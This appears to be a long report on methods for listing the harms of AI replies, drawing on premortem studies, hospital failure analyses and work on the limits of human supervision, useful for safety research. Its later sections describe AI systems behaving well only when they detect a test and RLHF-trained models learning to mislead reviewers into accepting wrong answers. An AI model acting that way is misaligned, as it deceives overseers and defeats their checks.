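| Open | What could go wrong if a user follows this reply? |
| Premortem | It is three months later. A user followed this reply and came to serious harm. Explain what happened. |
| Worst case | What is the worst thing that could happen to a user who follows this reply, and how would it come about? |
| Guided walk | For each step in the reply: how could it fail, why, what would follow, and would anyone notice in time? |

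The guided walk comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team goes through every part of a machine or step of a process. The antidepressant reply has four steps: reassure the user, halve the dose, stop after two weeks and tell the doctor at the next appointment. An open question draws reviewers' attention to the dose, while the walk makes them look at the fourth step too and notice that the appointment may come long after the user has stopped the drug.

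If the table only has rows for the steps in a reply, reviewers have nowhere to record a missing step. For example, the antidepressant reply doesn't include a question about which drug the user takes. The form therefore needs a final row for omissions.

EFCOG's records suggest that a walk finds failures that a premortem misses. Of the 425 risks in the projects' final registers, 313 came from premortems and 112 only from later reviews, which went through each project one activity at a time. EFCOG points out that the teams also knew more about their projects by then, so the guided format may not explain all the additional risks. Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that checklists are often too general and can narrow what people imagine. It therefore seems sensible to let reviewers write freely first and do the walk afterwards.

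Two experiments at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with the worst-case question. In the first, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task and gave similar numbers of reasons for failure with either question. In the second, 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them and gave more reasons with the premortem. In both experiments, people gave different kinds of reasons depending on the question. A panel with enough reviewers could therefore ask half of them one question and half the other, though a longer or more varied list is not necessarily more accurate.

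Reviewers may also concentrate on replies that are too permissive and forget that caution can do harm. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), on forecasting with AI models, uses a premortem prompt with two scenarios, one in which the consensus forecast was far too high and one in which it was far too low. Safety reviewers could likewise imagine one scenario in which a user came to harm because the reply was too permissive and another in which a user came to harm because it was too cautious. The researchers wrote their prompt for AI models, so its effect on people is unknown.

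### Where the 30% figure comes from

Guides to the premortem often include the claim that it makes people 30% better at identifying the causes of failure. In an influential version of this claim, Klein writes that imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Klein credits 1989 research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington.

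Mitchell and colleagues found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Collins points out in *The premortem* that this research did not show an increase in correct reasons. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so if a reviewer lists 13 failures instead of 10, the three extra ones could all be far-fetched.

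Other writers have changed the claim further. EFCOG cites Klein's article for an increase of "up to" 30% in the ability to identify risks. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) applies the figure to AI design, and a Saylor Academy textbook attributes it to a different exercise.

| Source | What people do | What rises by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues, as Collins reports | Treat the event as certain | Number of reasons |
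| Klein | Imagine that the event has happened | Ability to identify reasons correctly |
| EFCOG | Assume that the project has failed | Ability to identify risks ("up to" 30%) |
| *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* | Work backwards from imagined failures | Ability to identify reasons |
| Saylor Academy | Imagine what could go wrong | Ability to identify reasons |

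The textbook's version is the furthest from the research because it asks people to imagine what could go wrong, which is the ordinary exercise that the premortem is supposed to improve on.

Mitchell and colleagues also found that presenting an event as certain mattered more than whether people placed it in the past or the future. People gave longer explanations for events presented as certain and relied more on specific episodes. Asking reviewers to imagine that it is "three months later" may therefore add little, and "This reply will seriously harm a user. Explain how" might work just as well. A usable entry also has to describe a specific episode, so this finding supports the premortem wording better than the 30% figure does.

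The drawback of telling reviewers that an output has caused harm is that it may not have caused any. Reviewers who are told that a recipe for boiled eggs seriously injured somebody will probably think of a way it could have happened, and their list could look as alarming as the one for the antidepressant reply. The number of failures on a list is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an output is.

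### Lower confidence is not better judgement

Most experiments on premortems have measured people's confidence in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins's summary, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then wrote solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

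Keysor and colleagues found a similar fall in confidence in a study of 53 students who assessed their plan for changing a password after a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The researchers conclude that the premortem led to "better idea generation", but they measured only confidence and understanding.

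A fall in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. Suppose reviewers think that each of two replies is safe for 80% of users, when the true figures are 95% for the first and 40% for the second. A premortem lowers both estimates to 60%. The error for the second reply shrinks from 40 points to 20, but the error for the first grows from 15 to 35. An experiment would show better judgement only if it used plans of known quality and confidence fell more for the bad ones.

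Some of the fall could come from the instruction itself. In a 1975 experiment, Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out thought that outcome had been more likely all along. Imagining a failure as real might have a similar effect. Fischhoff's finding is less secure than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication and two failed ones.

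For safety reviews, the rise in confidence after writing solutions may matter more than the earlier fall. Reviewers who have just suggested four fixes may feel reassured about a reply that nobody has changed yet. If the form also includes a safety score, reviewers should give it before suggesting fixes, and at the same point for every output.

#### Evidence about quality

Collins also describes an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) that did examine the quality of people's answers. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The plan came from a real case, so an expert panel could compare the teams' lists with what had gone wrong. The panel did not know which technique each team had used.

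Premortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding "black swans", unlikely but serious events missed in the real case. These results are much better evidence than a change in confidence, but the 101 participants formed only about 20 teams, roughly 10 for each technique. Plausible but obvious risks also earned no credit, though obvious failures can still hurt users.

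Another experiment at Michigan Technological University measured how well people carried out their plans. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six field exercises under time pressure. With a premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to become fixated than with a standard military method, and planning took no longer. The cadets could act on the problems they had foreseen, but reviewers of AI outputs usually hand their lists to somebody else.

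### Blaming the user

Premortems can also change which causes people think of. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran four studies with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals, or solved anagrams. Some then imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything.

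The premortem lowered people's confidence, but it also made them more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, instead of their own skill or effort. The contrast was clearest with people who had imagined success. The premortem did not affect whether people acted to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

These participants were explaining their own failures, so they had a reason to protect their self-image. An outside reviewer of an AI reply has less reason to do so. The risk of self-protective explanations is greater when a developer's staff review their own system. They might write that the user ignored the advice to tell the doctor, instead of writing that the reply let the user stop the drug before seeing the doctor.

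Asking reviewers separately about internal and external causes of failure might help. MITRE's *Premortem Canvas* (2019), a worksheet from an American non-profit research organisation, has separate prompts for what the team did, what it failed to do, what other people did and which assumptions were wrong. A form for AI outputs could ask which words in the reply contributed to the harm, what was missing from the reply, and what the user or others did.

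Outside causes still belong on the list, because developers can often do something about them. If users are likely to skip the last line of a reply, the developer can move the advice about the doctor to the first line.

### Prompts for checking an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question on people checking AI output, though the subject was office writing, not safety. The 214 participants each worked through five tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task, they read a plan by GPT-4o and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a planted failure: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps.

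One group received an "Assumptions" prompt, which asked them to choose a step in the plan and work out what the AI had assumed when it included that step. A second group received a "WhatIf" prompt, which asked them to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft. Ghosh and colleagues counted accepting a flawed plan or draft as over-reliance.

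Over-reliance was lowest with the Assumptions prompt and highest with the WhatIf prompt. No other two groups differed significantly, so neither prompt was significantly different from no prompt. The claim in the abstract that Assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" goes further than this result. The effect was also small (Cramér's V was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the test seems to have treated each person's three judgements as if they came from three different people, which can make a difference look more certain than it is.

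A second analysis, which unlike the first allowed for repeated judgements, appears to contradict it. The odds of accurate feedback with the Assumptions prompt were only 0.45 times the odds with no prompt. However, this analysis puts all four groups in exactly the reverse of their order in the raw figures. It also shows that accurate feedback was more common on flawed plans than on sound ones, while the raw figures show the opposite. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the labels for accurate and inaccurate feedback. If so, the Assumptions prompt did beat having no prompt. Unless the researchers confirm this, the experiment is weak evidence for either prompt.

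The Assumptions prompt let participants pick from possible assumptions that GPT-4o had written for each step, while the WhatIf questions followed a fixed template. This extra information may have helped as much as the type of question did. In a safety review, a ready-made list could also steer reviewers towards failures that the AI model had already identified.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which prompt worked. They rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but over-reliance was not significantly lower in the group that got both prompts than in any other group.

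Asking about assumptions could still help, because a what-if question is about a step that fails, and the planted failures were in the plan itself. Carrying out every step perfectly would still have given a poor result. The antidepressant reply has the same kind of problem. Asking what happens if the user doesn't finish the two-week taper draws attention to the user's willpower, while asking what the reply assumes draws attention to the faults in the advice. The reply assumes that this drug is safe to stop in two weeks and that the user will see a doctor soon enough for it to matter.

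## How complete and repeatable lists of failures are

A panel can follow the listing procedure fully and still leave out a serious failure, and a second panel might write a very different list. The best evidence on both problems comes from hospitals. They have used failure mode and effects analysis, the source of the guided walk, since the early 1990s, and they keep records of incidents that researchers can check the lists against.

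### Two teams, one process

In 2009, two teams from teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers who ran the exercise compared the teams' work, and *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises the results. The last column gives shared entries as a percentage of all distinct entries.

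| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | about 50 | about 50 | 17 | 20% |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 | 23% |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 | 16% |

Each team missed about two thirds of the failures that the other found. They also disagreed completely about which five failures were the most urgent, so a manager who could fund only five fixes would have chosen different ones depending on which team did the analysis.

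Together, the two teams listed about 83 different failures. Some of the mismatch may come from the teams dividing the process into different numbers of smaller steps (23 and 29), since one failure on one team's list could appear as two on the other's. These results come from one pair of teams, and another pair might overlap more or less.

### Checking the lists against real incidents

A follow-up study, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the trust. The teams had foreseen 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The other two were prescriptions that specified the wrong route for getting the drug into the body.

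A researcher who spent two weeks following pharmacists on the wards mapped the same main steps as the teams, so the teams had not misunderstood the process. One plausible explanation is that people who go through a process step by step think about how staff could do each step badly and forget that staff might skip it.

Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 staff who had not joined the teams to comment on the lists. Only three replied, all senior doctors, but one of them named further items that the 14 participants had left out, including checks for allergies and a record of the patient's weight.

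The 41% miss rate is based on only 22 incidents, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. However, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) found a similar rate for lung radiotherapy at another English hospital. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, they report that their team's list did not cover 13 of 38 reported incidents (34%). Six of the 13 were delays and three were problems with appointment times.

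Incident reports also have gaps, because staff report only what they notice and choose to report. If a reported failure is missing from a list, the list is incomplete, but a list that includes every reported failure may still omit failures that nobody reported.

### How far the grades can be trusted

The antibiotic teams graded most failures fairly severe and expected most of them to happen at least once a month. The staff who reported similar incidents recorded little or no harm and mostly expected a repeat about once a year. Shebl and colleagues found no significant correlation between the teams' grades and the reporters' for either severity (0.42) or probability (0.77).

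The second figure, a correlation of 0.77, is strong and can miss statistical significance only when there are about seven data points or fewer. The comparison is therefore too small to show that the teams put the failures in the wrong order. The evidence that they graded the failures too high is better, but this could be because the teams were grading the harm a failure could cause, while the reporters were grading the harm it did cause on one occasion.

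Team members also disagree. In the radiotherapy study, each member graded 34 failures from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. For 17 of them, members' grades differed by more than five points on at least one scale. This is a strict test of agreement, because one outlier among the seven members is enough to produce such a gap. Still, random grading would have produced one for nearly every failure, so gaps on half of them show poor agreement.

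Many hospital teams multiply the three grades into a "risk priority number", which increases the disagreement between raters. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, a study of a form of whole-body radiotherapy, one rater's most urgent failure scored 90 and another's scored 420.

The lung radiotherapy list contains a real case of multiplied grades hiding a serious failure:

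| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching a patient's breathing when there is no need | 5 | 8 | 10 | 400 |
| Treating the wrong patient | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

Breathing coaching ranked first of all the failures listed, while treating the wrong patient was not in the top ten. When Gilmore and Rowbottom ranked the failures by severity first, treating the wrong patient tied for third and breathing coaching dropped out of the top ten.

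Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, suggest that teams should agree on grades through discussion, because this brings differences of opinion into the open. But someone who later sees only the agreed grade of 6 cannot tell whether everyone said 6 or half said 2 and half said 10. Reviewers of AI outputs should therefore write down their own grades before the discussion, and the organiser should keep them.

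### People barely notice what a list leaves out

The person who decides whether to release an AI system often has to judge how much is missing from a list of failures that others wrote. An experiment on cars that won't start suggests that people do this badly. In *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (2012, a reprint of a 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the causes of a failure into branches. Some participants saw the full tree, which had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the named branches removed.

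Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged to each branch. Participants who noticed that branches were missing should have added those branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later paper by the same researchers, gives the results.

| Participants | Branches removed | Share that "other" should have had | Share it got |
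|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A reader of an incomplete list is therefore likely to overrate the failures on it and forget the others.

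Slovic and colleagues seem too harsh in describing the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience, as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. With the full tree, mechanics gave "other" 6.0% and students gave it 7.8%. With the same three branches removed, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while the students moved only 16%. There were just 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who know more about a subject make this error less, though they still make it.

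In a second experiment, people who saw a tree with missing branches also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. This is the most worrying result for a safety review, because a careless panel with a short list could make an AI system look safer than a thorough panel would.

One objection is that the instructions called the remaining branches "major deficiencies". Participants could reasonably have concluded that anything left out was minor, so the experiment may be weaker evidence about human reasoning than it seems. But a manager who receives a list from a panel of specialists will probably make the same mistake of assuming that anything left out is minor.

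Adding an "other failures" line to the end of a list is unlikely to solve the problem, since the fault trees already had one. Telling the reader roughly how many failures are missing would be more useful.

How the organiser groups entries can also affect how much weight readers give them. In the 1978 experiments, participants gave a branch more importance when they were shown it as two branches. If the list for the antidepressant reply has one entry for dizzy drivers and another for dizzy users who fall downstairs, readers may give dizziness more weight than if one entry covered both.

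### Which AI failures people think of

In the fictional-chatbot study by Li and colleagues, about half of the participants read only a description of how someone was using the chatbot and had to say what could go wrong. They mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output in 27.8% of answers and made-up information in 26.7%. They rarely mentioned malicious use or improper data collection, although both are common in published reports of AI incidents.

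The other participants read about a specific failure and rated how likely it was. They tended to rate failures that came from how people use AI as the most likely. For instance, everyone who read about students handing in chatbot-written essays called this very likely. People can evidently recognise a failure as likely even when they don't think of it unprompted, which is a good argument for giving reviewers categories to consider.

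Each participant described only one failure, so the study doesn't show what a full list from these people would have contained. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the chatbot's user, and few people would imagine themselves as a malicious user. Familiarity with AI doesn't fix these gaps, since 93% of participants already used AI tools. The few who didn't use them mentioned improper data collection more often than those who did.

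#### Teams with an AI assistant

An AI assistant could suggest failures that people miss. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested this in ten workshops with 54 people. Some teams considered a companion chatbot, and others considered a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams had an assistant, built on GPT-4.1, that could give hints, refine ideas, group them and find related incidents.

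Govers and colleagues report that teams with the assistant produced 48% more "impacts" for the chatbot. But impacts include benefits and mitigations (ways to reduce a risk) as well as risks.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

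For risks alone, which are the closest match to failure listing, the increase was 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. The paper gives the overall increase for the kidney system as 22%, but the counts in its results table imply 41%.

Five raters judged the quality of each idea. For the chatbot, they found the risks listed by AI-assisted teams more plausible and more severe, though no more original. For the kidney system, most ratings showed no clear difference, but the raters found the AI-assisted teams' risks more specific to that system and their mitigations somewhat more effective.

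Both results are uncertain. The design implies only three teams per condition for the chatbot and two per condition for the kidney system, so one unusually productive team could account for much of the difference. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, and people without medical training may not recognise a better list of transplant risks. Nobody compared the lists with real failures, so the study measured how many failures the teams listed and how good the lists seemed, but not how much of the full range of failures they covered.

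For the chatbot, people on AI-assisted teams also felt more confident about assessing risks (3.80 out of 5, against 3.03) and less anxious. That extra confidence is dangerous if the assistant has blind spots. Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks the AI suggested were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do, while people thought more about long-term effects and society as a whole. One participant said the team became "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure. It therefore makes sense for people to finish their own lists before opening the assistant, as several participants preferred.

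### Estimating how many failures are missing

When two reviewers write separate lists, the organiser can use the overlap to estimate how many failures both of them missed. This method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

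Suppose one reviewer lists 12 ways in which the antidepressant reply could cause harm. A second reviewer lists 10, and 4 of them are also on the first list. The first reviewer has therefore found 4 of the second reviewer's 10 failures, or 40%. If the first reviewer found 40% of all the failures, then those 12 are 40% of the total, and the total is 30. In general,

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

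where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of failures on both. Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different failures. Their estimated coverage is 18 out of 30, or 60%, and about 12 failures are still missing.

With lists this short, the estimate depends heavily on how the organiser merges duplicates. If the organiser decides that one of the four matches is really two different failures, m falls to 3 and the estimate rises to 40. If the organiser finds a fifth match, the estimate falls to 24. If there are no matches, the formula gives no estimate.

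Far-fetched entries also distort the estimate, because usually only one person thinks of them. Suppose 3 of the first reviewer's entries and 2 of the second's could never happen, and none of these were shared. Removing them leaves 9 and 8 entries, with 4 shared, so the estimate should be (9 × 8) / 4 = 18. The organiser should therefore remove impossible failures and settle the merging rules before counting.

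#### When reviewers share a blind spot

The formula assumes the reviewers find failures independently. But people with similar training tend to find the same failures and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low.

The organiser's estimate would be too low if the antidepressant reply had 60 possible failures and 30 of them depended on facts about slow-release tablets that neither reviewer knew. Both reviewers could think of the other 30, so they could write the same lists as before, with 12 and 10 entries and 4 in common, and the organiser would again calculate a total of 30. The lists would actually cover 18 of the 60 failures, or 30%, and the organiser could not tell from them that 42 failures were missing instead of 12.

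The estimate can be too low even when each reviewer could find any of the failures. Suppose 20 of the 60 failures are obvious, so each reviewer finds half of them, and 40 are obscure, so each reviewer finds only one in 20. On average, each of the two reviewers will list 12 failures, and about 5 will appear on both lists. The estimated total is then about 28, less than half the true number.

The antibiotic teams are a real example. Their lists had about 50 failures each, with 17 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 147. Together, the teams had found 83. Neither team listed omitted doses, and the overlap between their lists could not have shown that both had missed this failure.

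The formula can overestimate the total number of failures when reviewers have very different specialities. If a pharmacist lists 12 failures that mostly concern the drug, a lawyer lists 10 that mostly concern privacy, and they share only one, the formula gives 120. It is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum when the reviewers have similar backgrounds and the organiser has cleaned up their lists.

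Suggestions from an AI assistant make the estimate harder to trust. If two reviewers accept the same suggestions, their lists overlap more and the estimated number of missing failures may fall, even though neither reviewer has thought of anything new. The organiser should calculate the estimate from the failures reviewers listed before they saw any suggestions.

### What improves coverage, and what it costs

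Adding reviewers helps most at first, because the first few find nearly all the obvious failures. The table uses the same invented mix of 20 obvious and 40 obscure failures.

| Independent reviewers | Obvious failures found | Obscure failures found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 32% |
| 5 | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| 10 | 20 | 16 | 60% |

Going from five reviewers to ten doubles the cost and raises the share of failures found by 13 percentage points. Nearly all of the additional failures are obscure, but finding them may still be worth the cost for medical advice, where an obscure failure can kill someone.

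Hospital figures give some idea of how much staff time a failure analysis takes. Westgard cites an estimate of 96 staff hours for a typical analysis, based on eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises new teams to allow 10 to 15 hours of meetings, even for a narrow topic. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) reports that small teams at a Finnish children's hospital spent only two to four hours on each of eight processes. Multiplying each team's size by its hours gives a total of about 100 staff hours for 59 failures. Even so, staff had no time for 7 of the 19 proposed analyses.

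The radiotherapy analysis took only 29.5 staff hours for 36 failures. Gilmore, who led the exercise, saved time by listing the first 34 failures alone and sending them to the team, which removed two and added four. However, the fault-tree experiments suggest that the other members would hardly notice what was missing from the initial list. Starting from one person's list also rules out a capture-recapture estimate, because there are no independent lists to compare.

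Recruiting different kinds of people is the best protection against shared blind spots, but a mix of professions is not always enough. The radiotherapy team had two cancer doctors, two physicists and three radiographers, and most of the incidents it failed to foresee were delays and appointment problems. A booking clerk or a patient might have thought of those. For the antidepressant reply, someone who has struggled to get a doctor's appointment could be more useful than a second pharmacist.

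The main drawback of a mixed panel is the effort of recruiting it. For the antibiotic study, the researchers invited 70 people and recruited 14. Some members also can't grade every failure. In the whole-body radiotherapy study, some doctors and radiotherapists left grades blank. These members can still list failures and leave the grading to others.

**Prompts by category** take each reviewer only a few minutes once they are written. A good starting point would be the kinds of failure that Slovic and colleagues say experts tend to overlook, including human error, harm that builds up slowly, people's reactions to safety measures, and a single event that disables several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, for example, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. In the antidepressant case, a return of depression could be such an event, since it might make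 the user less likely both to recognise the problem and to see the doctor.

As with the guided walk, reviewers should see the categories after they write freely, and they should use a different colour for anything they add. If they add many new failures, the free lists were far from complete and the panel probably needs more people. If they add almost none, the next hour is better spent with a reviewer from a different background.

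## When the outputs are unfamiliar to the reviewer

A reviewer of the antidepressant reply knows what a chat reply is, can read it in a minute and can ask a pharmacist about anything doubtful. AI systems now produce a lot of work for which at least one of these isn't true.

The type of output may be new to the reviewer. For example, the system might stop giving advice about the taper and start managing it, by sending the pharmacy a standing order that lowers the user's dose every two weeks. A reviewer who has judged thousands of replies but no standing orders may not think to ask whether the user can cancel the order.

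A reviewer may lack the expertise to judge an output. For example, certain antidepressants slow the breakdown of other drugs, so stopping one can change how much of a heart medicine stays in the blood. If a reply tells the user not to worry about this, a schoolteacher reviewing the reply can understand every word and still not know whether the advice is right.

The record of what the system did may also be too long to read in full. After three months of managing the taper, the system might have logged 4,000 actions, including web searches, calendar entries and messages to the pharmacy. The reviewer would understand almost any of them but has only an hour to review them.

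Practice on similar outputs helps reviewers judge a new type of output, and a specialist helps with a hard subject, but even a specialist can't read 4,000 actions in an hour. These problems can also occur together. AISI warns that people who audit AI-run research may often be unfamiliar with the code, and there may be a great deal of it.

### How each task can fail

A paired comparison produces an answer even when the reviewer has no basis for one. For example, a schoolteacher who can't tell which of two replies about a heart medicine is right will still pick one, perhaps because it is longer, more confident or better laid out, and that choice is recorded in the same way as an informed one.

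Surface signs are sometimes useful. AISI notes that people who aren't experts can judge whether a human expert is trustworthy from tone, confidence and crispness, and asks whether similar signs exist for AI systems. One reason to doubt this is that a person who draws up a week-by-week table has usually thought about each week, whereas an AI system can produce the table as easily for a dangerous schedule as for a safe one.

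Even a competent, unbiased reviewer does little better than chance when the records are long. Suppose one of two records contains a single harmful action, and the reviewer has time to read a random tenth of each. The reviewer finds the harmful action 10% of the time and otherwise guesses, so they pick the safer record in 10% + (½ × 90%) = 55% of cases. If the harmful record has a tidier summary, and reviewers who find nothing wrong choose that record 60% of the time, they pick the safer one in only 10% + (40% × 90%) = 46% of cases. Some harms involve two actions that each look innocent alone, such as opening a medical file and later emailing an attachment to the user's employer, and the reviewer has only a 1% chance of reading both.

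A reviewer's ignorance is easier to see in failure listing than in paired comparison. If the schoolteacher lists only "could interact with other medicines", the organiser can look for someone better placed to judge the output. A list that looks full but has gaps is more dangerous. A reviewer who sees a standing order for the first time will probably list failures that also occur in replies, such as a taper that is too fast, and omit those specific to standing orders, such as carrying on after the user has changed their mind. Readers of the list will hardly notice the omission if they behave like the participants in the fault-tree experiments.

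Some AI failures may have no human precedent for a reviewer to recall. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check file names.

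Only part of this rests on measurement:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers accept wrong outputs that are well presented | Measured, for outputs shown one at a time |
| Reviewers choose between outputs partly by length or layout | Likely, from studies of lawyers and clinicians judging work in their own fields |
| Lists leave out whole kinds of failure | Measured, for hospital processes that the teams knew well |
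| Comparisons and lists get worse as outputs become less familiar | Inference |

### Five limits on human supervision

In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 account of why people struggle to supervise AI, Voudouris and colleagues name five limits. The examples below apply them to the antidepressant case.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Judgement is biased and depends on context | A two-week taper seems reasonable alone and rushed beside a three-month plan |
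| People hold different and disputed values | Reviewers disagree about helping a user who has decided to stop tomorrow |
| Attention and throughput are limited | Nobody reads all 4,000 actions |
| Counterfactual reasoning is limited | A reviewer can't work out what would have happened if the pharmacy had not caught a wrong dose |
| Lack of expertise limits verification | The schoolteacher can't check the claim about the heart medicine |

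Biases and disputed values affect familiar outputs too. The other limits matter more as outputs become longer and more technical.

Failure listing is almost entirely counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would happen if things were different. Comparing outputs also requires it. Suppose one system ordered ten times the right dose and the pharmacy rejected the order, while another ordered the right dose and the parcel arrived late. A reviewer who judges by what happened may prefer the first record because the user was not harmed.

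A reviewer's lack of expertise limits both tasks. A non-specialist can sometimes check a specialist's answer without being able to produce it, for example by following a reference to a drug's official leaflet. This makes comparison possible if both replies give their sources. Checking sources helps less with listing failures, because the leaflet won't help a reviewer who doesn't know there is anything to look up.

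#### Tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed

Bowkis and colleagues, also from the Institute, consider people who have to check safety research done by AI systems. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph even though nobody can fully define what a bus looks like. Fuzzy tasks are difficult to supervise when people make systematic errors on them, because asking more people doesn't help.

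One such task is adding up evidence. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if they all share the same blind spot, for instance because the system behaves well whenever it detects a test, the chance is still 20%. A reviewer who correctly judges each test to be sound could therefore still be far too confident in the combined result.

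Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that people are worst at catching. In an invented example, a system makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training removes exactly the errors that reviewers catch, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain. The work now has 26 errors instead of 100, but if reviewers check similar work with the same skill, they will catch only 9 of the 26, or 35%. Their success on older outputs is therefore a poor guide to their success on newer ones, and tests with planted failures will overstate the share of errors they catch if those failures resemble the errors that training has already removed.

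One objection is that science has always relied on fallible judgement. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that an AI developer may not get a second try, because a dangerous system could do catastrophic damage before anyone discovers the mistake. This is a good reason for caution, but they did not measure how often reviewers miss such errors.

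### Wrong answers that look right

An experiment from 2024, on small models that are now well out of date, did measure something close to this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to win approval and then tested whether people could spot their wrong answers. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's judgements.)

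In the reading task, 35 reviewers saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

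The table shows how often reviewers accepted a wrong output as correct, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. After training on judgements of similar arguments, reviewers were wrong about 58.5% of all the reading outputs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

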